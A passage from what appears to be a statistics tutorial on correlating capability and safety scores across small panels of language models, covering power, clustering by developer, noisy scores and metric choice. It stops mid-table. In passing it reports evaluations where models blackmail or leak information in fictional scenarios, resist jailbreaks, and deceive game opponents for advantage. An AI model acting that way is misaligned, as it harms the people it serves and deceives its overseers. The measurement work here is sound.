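The rank correlation between recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm went from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. "We read a trade-off into that disagreement early on", the researchers write. Such a trade-off would matter because developers would have to give up one kind of safety to get another.

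The early result was not statistically significant, because a rank correlation across seven models has to reach 0.79 in absolute value. Fisher's method gives an approximate interval from −0.94 to 0.22, which includes zero. A quarter of the random seven-model sets reached 0.5 in absolute value, which is unsurprising because seven independent models give a correlation that strong about 25% of the time when ρ is zero.

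Another of their early correlations did look convincing. Across the first nine models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.85 with the ability to recognise harmless behaviour, far beyond the critical value for nine models. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The approximate interval around the first estimate, 0.43 to 0.97, excludes the later value, so ordinary sampling error is a poor explanation for the drop. Researchers don't pick models at random, so the first nine may have differed systematically from the others. Alternatively, this may have been the most striking of many early correlations.

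The other main case is misalignment safety, meaning here how often a model avoids blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse across the original panel. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues added newer models in two stages to see whether this pattern held.

| Panel | Models | Correlation of capability with misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | −0.45 |
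| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 |
| All models together | 40 | −0.16 |

The data can't establish that the relation existed among older models and has disappeared in newer ones. The bootstrap interval for the change in correlation from the original panel to the combined one runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. Comparing the 21 old models with the 19 new ones as separate panels, using the method for two independent correlations, gives a p-value of about 0.11.

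A simpler explanation is that the original correlation of −0.45 was exaggerated. With 21 models, the threshold for statistical significance is about 0.43, so the correlation only just passed it, and Wang and colleagues followed it up because it stood out. Correlations chosen this way tend to shrink in new data. Their bootstrap interval for the original panel, from −0.85 to +0.09, had also included zero.

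Before the second stage, they predicted in writing that the combined correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude the original value. The estimate fell in that range, but the interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, still included the original −0.44 (the figure before they rescaled capability for the larger panel). They call the analysis exploratory because the combined panel contains the 21 models whose results suggested the idea, and because no outside party recorded the date of the prediction.

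Even with 40 models, the minimum detectable correlation is 0.43. Reliably detecting a true correlation of −0.16 would take about 300.

Wang and colleagues also show how to handle a null result from a small panel. After adjusting for capability, they found no significant correlation between any of the three widely run safety benchmarks and success at customer-service tasks; the strongest was −0.23. They reported that their minimum detectable correlation was about 0.62, so meaningful relationships remained possible. They did not present the result as proof that the benchmarks measure something separate from usefulness.

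### Power calculated from the observed correlation

A common mistake after a non-significant result is to put the study's own r into the power formula, find that the power was low, and conclude that the study may have missed a real relation because it had too few models. Power calculated this way is called observed power, or post hoc power. In the running example, it is the power for a ρ of 0.11 with 30 models, which is 9%.

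Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, called the practice "fundamentally flawed". The trouble is that observed power is only the p-value in another form. Both depend on the same number, the distance of the estimate from zero in standard errors. If that distance is d, then

observed power ≈ P(Z > 1.96 − d) + P(Z < −1.96 − d)

where Z follows a standard bell curve. A p-value of 0.05 means that d is 1.96, so the observed power is about 50%. A larger p-value means a smaller d and a lower observed power. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, however many models the team tested. As the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* points out, people calculate it in the hope of showing that a test failed because the sample was too small, but a high p-value produces low observed power automatically.

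The studies of 30 and 320 models in the previous section had the same p-value, 0.56, and also have the same observed power, about 9%. But the larger study could detect a correlation as weak as 0.16, while the smaller one could only detect correlations of at least 0.49, and observed power doesn't reflect this difference, which is the one that matters here.

Whether the 9% in the running example is legitimate depends on where the 0.11 came from. Before testing a single model, a team could correctly say that a panel of 30 would detect a true correlation of 0.11 9% of the time. But if the team measured 0.11, calculated 9% power from it, and concluded that it had probably missed a real relation, it would be treating a very noisy estimate as the truth. Gelman and Carlin accept power-like calculations after a study, but only with an effect size taken from outside its data.

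Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) disputes the broad version of this objection. It defends some calculations that use observed effect sizes and complains that people cite Hoenig and Heisey's article for more than it argued. But it agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test, which is the case here.

The team in the running example should report both the confidence interval, from −0.26 to 0.45, and the minimum detectable correlation of 0.49, calculated from n alone. Once the data are in, the interval is more useful because it shows which values of ρ remain plausible. The minimum detectable correlation shows how strong a correlation had to be for the study to be likely to detect it.

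### Ten models, and other justifications

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) recommends using "at least 10 models, preferably more", sampled at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods. The paper examines how developers validate a new benchmark by checking that it ranks models in much the same order as an established one. The measured agreement depended heavily on which models were compared. With small random sets of models, the standard deviation of Kendall's τ between two benchmarks approached 0.25.

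That advice suits its purpose, which is to make strong agreement reasonably stable, but it isn't based on a power calculation. Benchmarks that measure similar abilities tend to agree strongly, and in the paper's data most pairs of well-known benchmarks had a τ between 0.6 and 0.9. Ten models are usually enough to distinguish such agreement from none, at least near the upper end of that range. The estimate is still imprecise, since an r of 0.80 across ten models has a confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95. Ten models are nearly useless for detecting weak correlations, because the minimum detectable correlation is 0.79.

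Variety among the models matters as well as their number. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less when compared on models of similar strength than on models drawn from the whole range. Adding ten more models that all score about the same would therefore increase a study's power by less than the formula gives.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) cite the ten-model advice for their panel of 15 models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ran nine published tests of how persuasive AI models are to see whether the tests rank the models in the same order. They note that with 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.27, which is small enough "to distinguish strong agreement from little or no agreement".

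This is a fair description of what a study of 15 models can show, and it doesn't cover weak correlations. The results support it. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two tests was 0.25, with an interval over models from 0.00 to 0.50. That rules out strong agreement on average, but leaves open whether the tests agree moderately or not at all. Averaging over 28 pairs of tests helped less than the number of pairs suggests, because every pair used the same 15 models. Even a correlation of 0.50, between one of the tests and general capability, was not statistically significant (p = 0.056).

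*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) supports its panel of 27 models with power calculations. It proposes a score that predicts how well an image classifier will cope with unfamiliar images. This is not a safety study, but its reasoning would carry over. In simulations, 27 models gave a power of 96.6% for a true rank correlation of 0.7 and 68.2% for 0.5. The second figure is lower than the 77% in the table above, partly because rank correlations need slightly more data than Pearson correlations when scores are bell-shaped.

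This is a sound account of the design, but the paper then looks up the power at its own observed correlations, which ranged from 0.905 to 0.984, and reports that it exceeds 0.998. This is observed power again, used to make a strong result look stronger. A confidence interval is more informative. For an r of 0.905 across 27 models, Fisher's method gives an interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.96. The paper also says that its power rules out "under-powered false positives" for all the correlations it reports. One of those was only 0.311, across 44 medical models, with a p-value of 0.044. With 44 models, the minimum detectable correlation is about 0.41, so this is the kind of result that low power makes doubtful.

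The best example to copy is *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), in which Tang, Li and colleagues scored 79 models on seven kinds of imagination and nine kinds of hallucination (content that the prompt doesn't support). They then correlated each kind of imagination with each kind of hallucination. Since they had already collected their data, they reported "design sensitivity rather than achieved power", meaning they calculated what 79 models could detect without using their own results. In 10,000 simulated studies, the minimum detectable correlation was 0.31 for a single test.

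They also corrected for testing many correlations at once. Each set of scores produced 63 correlations, and a threshold strict enough to keep false positives rare across all of them raises the minimum detectable correlation to 0.45. The same correction would have a larger effect on a smaller panel, raising the minimum from 0.49 to about 0.67 for 30 models.

Tang and colleagues conclude that their panel of models is large enough to detect moderate and strong correlations, but not small ones. In their data, models that scored higher on imagination hallucinated less overall, with a correlation of about −0.41. Adjusting for a rough measure of capability shrank the correlation to −0.09. If the true correlation is that weak, even a study of 79 models would detect it only about 13% of the time.

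## Do 30 models count as 30 independent observations?

Thirty models usually don't count as 30 independent observations. If they come from six developers, they may provide only as much information about the correlation as 14 unrelated models would. In that case, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.11 widens from between −0.26 and 0.45 to between about −0.45 and 0.61. Methods that assume the models are independent therefore overstate the precision of the estimate when many of the models are related.

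### What models have in common

Models from one developer usually share much of their training data and the same team's safety methods. Often they also share base weights, the numbers a network learns in its first long training run, which the developer then adjusts to make several products. Two such models tend to have similar capability scores and similar safety scores, whether or not capability and safety are related. Models from different developers can also share base weights, because some developers build on weights that others have released.

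Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this similarity on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since any two accurate models will agree on right answers. The two wrong answers matched 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random guessing would give 33%, and 42% of the time across 349 models on the other, where guessing would give 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between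 them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher figures for forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation comes from how error is defined. It is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

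This similarity harms a correlation study when it is stronger within groups than between them, for example when Anthropic's models resemble one another more than they resemble Meta's. But if training on the same internet text raises every model's honesty score by ten points, the correlation stays the same, because calculating it subtracts the mean.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would provide as much information as the related models in the panel. For a correlation, it depends on how strongly each score clusters by developer. The usual measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of a score's variance that lies between developers rather than within them. An ICC of 0 means knowing the developer does not help predict the score, and an ICC of 1 means all of a developer's models score the same.

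The formula follows from the way r works. Apart from scaling, r is an average of products, one for each model, of its capability and safety measured from their means. If capability and safety are unrelated, the products of two models from the same developer correlate at ICCx × ICCy, where x is capability and y is safety. An average of correlated quantities varies more than an average of independent ones. With n models in equal groups of m, its variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICCx × ICCy, so

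effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICCx × ICCy]

Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same factor as an approximation for regression. They note that there is no problem if either score has an ICC of zero or if each group has only one member.

In the running example, suppose the 30 models come from six developers with five models each, and the ICCs are 0.5 for capability and 0.6 for safety. The factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the effective sample size is 30/2.2 = 13.6, or about 14 models. Putting 13.6 into Fisher's formula gives an interval from −0.45 to 0.61. The minimum detectable correlation rises from 0.49 to about 0.70.

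| ICC of capability | ICC of safety | Effective models | 95% interval around 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 30 | −0.26 to 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 22 | −0.33 to 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 14 | −0.45 to 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | −0.62 to 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | −0.77 to 0.85 |

In the last row, each developer's models are copies of one another, so the 30 models count as exactly six independent observations. Testing more models from the same developers helps only up to a limit. With ICCs of 0.5 and 0.6, six developers can never supply more than 6/(0.5 × 0.6) = 20 effective models, even if each released a hundred.

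Uneven groups reduce the effective number of models further. Cameron and Miller's correction for them amounts to replacing m with the group size averaged over models. If one developer supplies 15 of the 30 models and the other five supply three each, that average is 9, and the effective number of models drops to about 9.

The ICC of 0.6 assumed for safety is near the top of the plausible range. Wang and colleagues report figures for safety, adjusted for capability, among 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each. Differences between developers accounted for about 51% of the variance in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 67% of the variance in resisting jailbreaks. Chance alone would put about 19% of the variance between developers, and their corrected figures are 0.34 and 0.57.

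The ICC of capability depends partly on which models the researchers choose. If they test only each developer's best models, they may find that capability clusters heavily by developer. Including a small, a medium and a large model from every developer makes capability vary mostly within developers. If that lowers the ICC to 0.1, the 30 models count as about 24 independent observations.

### Deleting one developer at a time

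The formula requires ICCs, which can be estimated only crudely from six developers. A more direct check is to leave out each developer in turn and recompute the correlation. Wang and colleagues did this for 18 models from eight developers, where the correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and holding back from harmful tasks was +0.02. The recomputed correlations ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Readers can reproduce all eight correlations from the scores printed in the paper.

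| Developer left out | Models removed | Correlation among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 | +0.39 |
| Anthropic | 1 | +0.17 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | −0.04 |
| Google | 1 | −0.04 |
| Amazon | 2 | −0.05 |
| Mistral | 3 | −0.08 |
| OpenAI | 6 | −0.22 |

Two of Meta's three Llama models did very badly at recognising harmless behaviour and very well at not completing harmful tasks. Without Meta's models, the relation looks moderately positive. So the larger panel removed the evidence for a trade-off, but it didn't show that the correlation is close to zero.

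The range from −0.22 to +0.39 is not a confidence interval, because each recalculation still uses most of the same models. It can be turned into a standard error, however, by a method called the cluster jackknife:

standard error = √[(G − 1)/G × Σ(r₍g₎ − r)²]

Here G is the number of developers and r₍g₎ is the correlation without developer g. The eight values in the table give a standard error of about 0.46, compared with about 0.26 for 18 independent models. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, reports that in simulations of regressions, jackknife standard errors are more reliable than the usual ones when combined with a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight developers, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.36, and the interval extends beyond −1 and +1, so it rules out no possible correlation.

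Other results hold up when developers are left out one at a time. Wang and colleagues compared how capability relates to avoiding blackmail and leaks with how it relates to success at customer-service tasks, and found a contrast of −1.00. It stayed between −1.16 and −0.90 whichever of nine developers they left out. The jackknife interval from those nine values is about −1.55 to −0.45, only slightly wider than the interval they got by resampling models.

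### Resampling developers

The bootstrap can also draw whole developers instead of single models, which preserves the similarity among models from the same developer. Wang and colleagues did this for their strongest adjusted correlation, +0.72 across 19 models, between not completing harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks. The developer-level interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97, while Fisher's method, which treats the models as independent, would give roughly +0.38 to +0.89. The developer-level interval still excludes zero, but it shows that the correlation could be much weaker than Fisher's interval suggests.

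The choice of resampling unit can also decide whether an interval excludes zero. The same safety score seemed to predict resistance to jailbreaks better than avoidance of blackmail and leaks, with a difference of +0.59. Resampling models gave an interval from +0.07 to +1.10, but resampling developers gave one from 0.00 to +1.10.

Panels of AI models include very few developers for methods that treat each developer as a group. Cameron and Miller write that "few" can mean fewer than 20 groups or fewer than 50, depending on the data, and that with so few, standard methods produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Resampling whole developers from a set of six can produce only 462 different panels, some of which contain one developer six times. MacKinnon notes that resampling whole groups often performs poorly in simulations. The wild cluster bootstrap instead keeps every group and randomly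 flips the sign of its deviations from the fitted line. It often works better, but with six developers there are only 64 patterns of signs.

A sample of 41 models can amount to only five groups of similar models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models track what a character in a story wrongly believes, such as where a bottle of wine is after someone has moved it. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size (standard error 2 points, p < 0.001). That calculation treats the 41 models as independent observations, though they come from only five families and the researchers' own map of the models' behaviour showed strong clustering by family.

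With five groups, an estimate has to be 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant, and this one is about four. The result would therefore lose significance if clustering enlarged the standard error by about 40%, and by the formula above, an ICC product of 0.15 would be enough to do that. The product may be lower because the panel includes several sizes from some families. Other research also gives good reason to expect larger models to do better, but the p-value is still too small.

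### Multilevel models and one model per family

A multilevel model includes the grouping in the analysis. It splits each score into a part that all of a developer's models share and a part specific to the model:

score = overall mean + developer's part + model's own part

The analysis can then estimate one correlation between the parts of capability and safety that come from the developer, and another between the parts specific to each model. The two can differ, even in sign. For example, companies with more capable models might invest more in safety, while within each company the larger models might be harder to control.

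Linguists face a similar problem because related languages inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) fitted a model with a shared part for each language family to data on two grammatical features. The model described the data far better than one that treated languages as independent, and it showed a positive correlation between the features across families. But it was unclear whether the features were also correlated within families.

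For AI models, the correlation between developers has only one data point per developer, and with six points it must reach about 0.81 to be significant. The correlations within developers are no easier to estimate. In Wang and colleagues' larger panel, the rank correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.71 for Anthropic's five models, +0.59 for OpenAI's eight, −0.90 for Alibaba's five and −1.00 for Mistral's four. The average over six developers, weighted by number of models, was −0.14. These differences could be real, but even if capability and behavior were unrelated, four models would give a rank correlation of +1 or −1 one time in twelve. A multilevel model also needs correct assumptions about how observations within a group are related, as Cameron and Miller stress. A small panel can hardly test those assumptions.

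The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family. This is easy to explain, but it shrinks the running example to six models and raises the minimum detectable correlation to 0.92. There are also 15,625 ways to pick one of five models from each of six developers, so a team could, deliberately or not, settle on a panel that gives a convenient result. Averaging each developer's scores avoids that choice but still leaves only six data points.

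Using one model per family doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so their nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. That figure applies to the accuracy of a majority vote, not to a correlation between two scores. But it does show that coming from different companies is only weak evidence that models are independent.

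When developers don't disclose a model's ancestry, researchers can try to infer it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, PhyloLM, which treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as its variant of that gene. Models with similar variants count as close relatives. The paper finds that its own measure ranks pairs of models differently from PhyloLM, so an inferred family tree depends on the method.

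Discarding related models also removes some of the most useful comparisons. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had models play simple games in which they could announce one move and make another. The models included two versions of a Qwen model, one trained to reason at length before answering, and a similar pair from Mistral. In both pairs, the reasoning version misled the other player far more often when doing so was to its advantage. Comparing two such similar versions gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning training than comparing two unrelated models would, though the reasoning versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

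### More prompts do not add models

A study with 30 models and 200 prompts has 6,000 responses, but treating them as 6,000 independent observations can make a correlation look more precise than it is. Suppose the team copies each model's two average scores onto 200 rows, one for each prompt. The correlation is still 0.11, but Fisher's formula with n = 6,000 gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.13. The rows for each model are identical, so both ICCs are 1, and with a group size of 200, the effective sample size is 6,000/200 = 30.

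Cameron and Miller describe a classic economics study in which observations from the same group were much less alike. The study related the wages of 18,946 workers to characteristics of the 49 states where they lived. Only about 3% of the unexplained variation in wages was between states, yet the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the naive ones. The state characteristics were the same for everyone in a state, just as a capability score is the same for every response from a model.

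Extra prompts make each model's score more precise, but often there is little left to gain. In Wang and colleagues' study, the largest standard error of a model's score was between 13% and 25% of the spread among models, across the five measures they checked. The small number of models and developers is what limited the study.

Taylor and Bergen chose their number of trials with a power calculation, which gave 138 per condition. That was appropriate for testing whether one model misleads more in one game than in another. But they also correlated the models' strategic deception with their scores on reasoning tests, using a sample of 17 models from six developers. The four correlations they call significant ran from 0.53 to 0.59. With 17 independent models, the critical value is 0.48. If the ICCs for both scores were about 0.5, the effective sample would be roughly 11 models. With 11, the critical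 value is 0.60, which none of the four correlations reaches.

The forum post *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* shows the same confusion of units within a single model. Its author asked 22 models how much they would want to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness and intelligence. Each model answered each question five times on a scale from 1 to 5. The author then correlated each model's answers with the author's own ratings of how aligned each trait is. The correlation was above 0.5 for most models, but for xAI's Grok 4.1 it was 0.037, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.08.

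That interval treats about 1,700 responses as independent, but they are repeated answers to 346 questions. With n = 346, the interval is about −0.07 to 0.14. Even 346 may be too many, because wanting to be more honest and wanting to be less honest are closely related. With 173 traits, the interval is −0.11 to 0.19. The post acknowledges in a footnote that the true unit is the question, not the response, but says this doesn't change the conclusions. That is fair for Grok 4.1, since the correlation is weak either way. However, the post is inconsistent, because its intervals match a sample of 1,700 but its p-values for comparing two models, such as 0.002 for Grok 4 against Grok 4.1, match a sample of 346.

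More importantly, the correlation of 0.037 describes one model's answers. Its observations are traits, so adding more of them would not show how models differ from one another. The post's broader finding that developers diverge is based on 22 models from five developers, and the six models with the lowest correlations are all versions of Grok.

### Which models is the claim about?

All these calculations assume that the panel is a sample from a larger population, which researchers can reasonably dispute. If a company is choosing among 30 models and has tested all 30, then 0.11 is the correlation among its options, and there is no sampling error to test for because no models were left out. Wang and colleagues take this view of several of their results, which they call "fixed-roster descriptions".

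Sampling error shrinks gradually as a team tests a larger share of the existing models. Suppose 40 models are on the market and a team tests 30 of them, chosen at random. The standard error is then multiplied by √[(N − n)/(N − 1)], where N is the size of the population and n is the number tested. Here that factor is √(10/39), or 0.51, and if the models are independent, the interval narrows to between −0.08 and 0.29. If the team tests all 40, the factor is zero, but some uncertainty remains because a model can score differently on another run.

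But the descriptive view fits few published claims. A claim that capable models are safer, or that capability and safety are unrelated, is about models in general, including those that don't exist yet. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that some model can do a thing from claims about all models. One well-tested model can establish the first kind. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* relies on this when it argues that a single developer's models are enough to refute the idea that every training process leads to aligned preferences. A correlation across a panel is evidence for a claim about all models, so the number and variety of models in the panel matter.

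Claims about future models are hard to support because nobody can sample those models. A panel consists of the models that companies had released and researchers could access, and later models may come from new developers using new methods. A confidence interval doesn't account for that possibility, even after a correction for clustering. The interval is still defensible as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, since it shows how much r could vary if the same kinds of developers had produced somewhat different models. The true uncertainty can be larger, as shown by the correlation that faded when Wang and colleagues added newer models. Trott and colleagues write that they don't know what a representative sample of language models would look like, and they limit their claims to the models they tested.

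## Why might a real relation appear as a weak correlation?

A real relation can appear as a weak correlation if the scores are noisy, the models barely differ, the metric measures something other than what the researchers intended, the relation is curved or reverses among models from the same developer, or a third factor such as release date offsets it. In all of these cases, adding independent models would narrow the confidence interval, but around a misleading value.

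### Noisy scores

A model that takes the same benchmark twice will often get two slightly different scores. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between models and not from this noise. Noise scatters the points on the plot, which weakens the correlation even if no model's score is too high or too low on average. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* restates the formula:

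r ≈ ρ × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the correlation between noise-free scores, ρ, is 0.16, and the measured scores have a reliability of 0.8 for capability and 0.6 for safety. The observed correlation would then be about 0.16 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.11. To detect the relation with 80% power, a team would need about 300 models if the scores were noise-free, but about 650 with these noisy scores.

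Researchers can check for noise by splitting the questions into random halves and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the whole test is 2h/(1 + h), by the Spearman–Brown formula. Wang and colleagues got reliabilities between 0.96 and 0.99 for most of their benchmarks, so noise from the choice of questions explains almost none of their weak correlations. The exception was avoiding blackmail and leaks, where h was 0.54 and the reliability 0.70, but even that would shrink a correlation by only about 16%. The halves in that case were the blackmail scenarios and the leaking scenarios, so the low agreement may mean that these are different behaviours.

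Split halves can't reveal noise that affects a whole run, so finding it requires reruns. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), safety scores from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points (out of 100) for the safer systems, and scores from nine runs differed by only 0.9 points. The 0.9 understates the error because those nine runs are part of the ten-run average. If the runs are independent, the ten-run average is itself probably off by nearly 3 points.

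Identical reruns can also miss variation caused by irrelevant details of the prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) changed the date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Accuracy changed, but not in a consistent direction. Across pairs of models or datasets, a given date moved both accuracies in the same direction only 51% of the time. Reruns should therefore vary such details.

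Once the reliabilities are known, dividing the observed 0.11 by 0.69 recovers the correlation of 0.16. The same division widens the confidence interval from [−0.26, 0.45] to [−0.38, 0.65] and leaves the p-value at 0.56. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, points out that the usual interval treats the reliabilities as exact, and adds a term for their uncertainty. That term grows with the square of the correlation, so it matters a good deal for an observed correlation of 0.6 but hardly at all for 0.11, where the small panel is by far the larger problem.

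Very low reliability limits how strong a correlation a study can find. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with human workers and estimates a reliability of 0.093 for the workers' average ratings by occupation. Even a perfect measure could then correlate with those ratings at no more than about √0.093, or 0.30. The paper stresses that the reliability estimate is uncertain, and its interval implies a limit anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40.

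All of this assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. Measurement error can also bias an association upwards, as *Writing a discussion section* notes. For example, if one AI grader marks both benchmarks and overrates long answers, wordy models will score too high on both.

### Narrow range and ceilings

A correlation measures the size of a trend relative to the scatter around it. In a panel of only top models, capability varies little, so the trend produces only small differences in the other variable, while the scatter stays the same. If capability is normally distributed, its spread among the most capable quarter of models is about half its spread in the whole population. A correlation of 0.22 across the whole population would then appear as about 0.11 in that quarter.

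The standard correction uses the ratio of the two spreads. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* explains that a ratio of 0.5 means doubling the observed correlation, and that the correction is legitimate only with accurate figures for both spreads. Doubling is an approximation that works for weak correlations. With a strong correlation of 0.80, halving the spread reduces it to 0.55, not 0.40. A researcher can estimate the ratio by comparing the standard deviation of capability in the panel with that on a broad leaderboard.

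Whether to correct a correlation for restricted range depends on the claim. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed it. The exam was meant to separate those people from the ones who failed. But if the claim is only about today's most capable models, a panel of those models is the right sample and no correction is needed.

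A correlation can look weak when many models get the maximum score on a test, because the test can't rank them. Wang and colleagues first measured resistance to jailbreaks with a single role-play prompt, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. When they averaged over three jailbreak prompts, no model had the maximum score, and the correlation between jailbreak resistance and not completing harmful tasks, adjusted for capability, rose from +0.50 to +0.72.

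The ceiling probably explains only a small part of that rise. If the underlying scores follow bell curves, having half the models at the ceiling lowers a Pearson correlation of 0.50 to about 0.43, and rank correlations fall even less. One of the added prompts gave +0.70 by itself, so the choice of prompt seems to have mattered more. A ceiling weakens a correlation much more when nearly all the models reach it. With 90% of the models at the ceiling, the same correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.26.

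Some safety benchmarks are saturated. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked at HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests, and found that models passed 92% to 94% of items on average in three of the suite's four datasets on refusing harmful requests. A quick check for saturation is to compare the best model's score with the median model's. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and dropped any benchmark where that gap was below 0.05 on a normalised scale. The remedy is harder questions, because a question that every model passes can't distinguish between them.

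### The choice of metric

The same answers to the same questions can give a strong or a weak correlation, depending on how one scores them. Wang and colleagues' results for R-Judge are an example. Of its 571 records of agents' behaviour, 301 are unsafe and 270 harmless. Four scores are possible:

- Recall is the share of the unsafe records that the model catches.
- Specificity is the share of the harmless records that it correctly labels harmless.
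- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.
- F1, the official score, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the records labelled unsafe that really are.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Score for always answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 | 0.50 |
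| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 | 0.00 |

Judging by rank correlations across 20 models, a team would conclude that R-Judge largely tracks capability if it reported F1, but hardly tracks it if it reported specificity.

A likely explanation is that a model's labels depend both on how well it can tell unsafe records from harmless ones and on how suspicious it is when in doubt. Suspicion raises recall and lowers specificity, so averaging the two removes most of its effect. What remains is the ability to tell the records apart, which is closely related to capability. Specificity alone also depends on suspicion, which apparently isn't closely related to capability, and this would weaken the correlation between specificity and capability.

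F1 also has a flaw, because it counts harmless records only when a model wrongly flags them. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below that. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless records and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 96%, yet both have an F1 of about 0.70, calculated from their other scores.

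A real relation can appear as a weak correlation because the result depends on which metric is used to score the benchmark. Wang and colleagues estimated how R-Judge performance relates to avoiding blackmail and leaks, adjusting for capability. The correlation was +0.41 using specificity and −0.46 using recall, neither of them significant. No single metric gives the true correlation. For someone worried about false alarms, specificity is the relevant metric, so a weak correlation with specificity answers their question even if another metric gives a strong one. Researchers can check how much the metric matters by naming a main one beforehand and then computing the correlation under every standard metric. Picking the strongest afterwards produces false positives.

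Averaging measures of different things can also hide a relation. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless requests that only look dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 across 134 models. If capability correlated at +0.3 with one of these skills and −0.3 with the other, a "safety score" that gave them equal weight would show a correlation of zero. Correlating capability with each skill separately avoids this problem.

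Two tests may also correlate weakly because they are scored differently. In Desai and colleagues' data, benchmarks with the same scoring format (such as multiple choice, or free answers marked by an AI grader) tended to correlate, and sharing a format predicted correlation about twice as well as sharing a subject. A weak correlation between a multiple-choice exam and an AI-graded safety test may therefore be partly due to their different formats. A second safety test in another format would help show whether it is.

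### Curved relations

Suppose five models have capability scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and safety scores of 90, 70, 60, 70 and 90. Safety depends entirely on capability, but r is zero because the fall in safety up to a capability of 60 cancels the rise after it. A rank correlation is also zero, because ranking only straightens relations that always rise or always fall.

Such a curve is plausible in AI safety. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent and a strong one because it refuses, while the models in between try and succeed. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of Wang and colleagues' 18 models, had the highest safety score, 0.89. The obvious way to check for a curve is to draw a scatter plot, then fit a regression with a squared term for capability. With 30 models, random scatter can easily look like a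 curve, so a curve that nobody predicted should be tested on new data.

### Opposite trends within and between developers

A relation can run one way among each developer's models and the other way across developers. Here is an imaginary panel of nine models:

| Developer | Capability of its three models | Safety of the same models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 68, 60, 52 |
| B | 50, 60, 70 | 78, 70, 62 |
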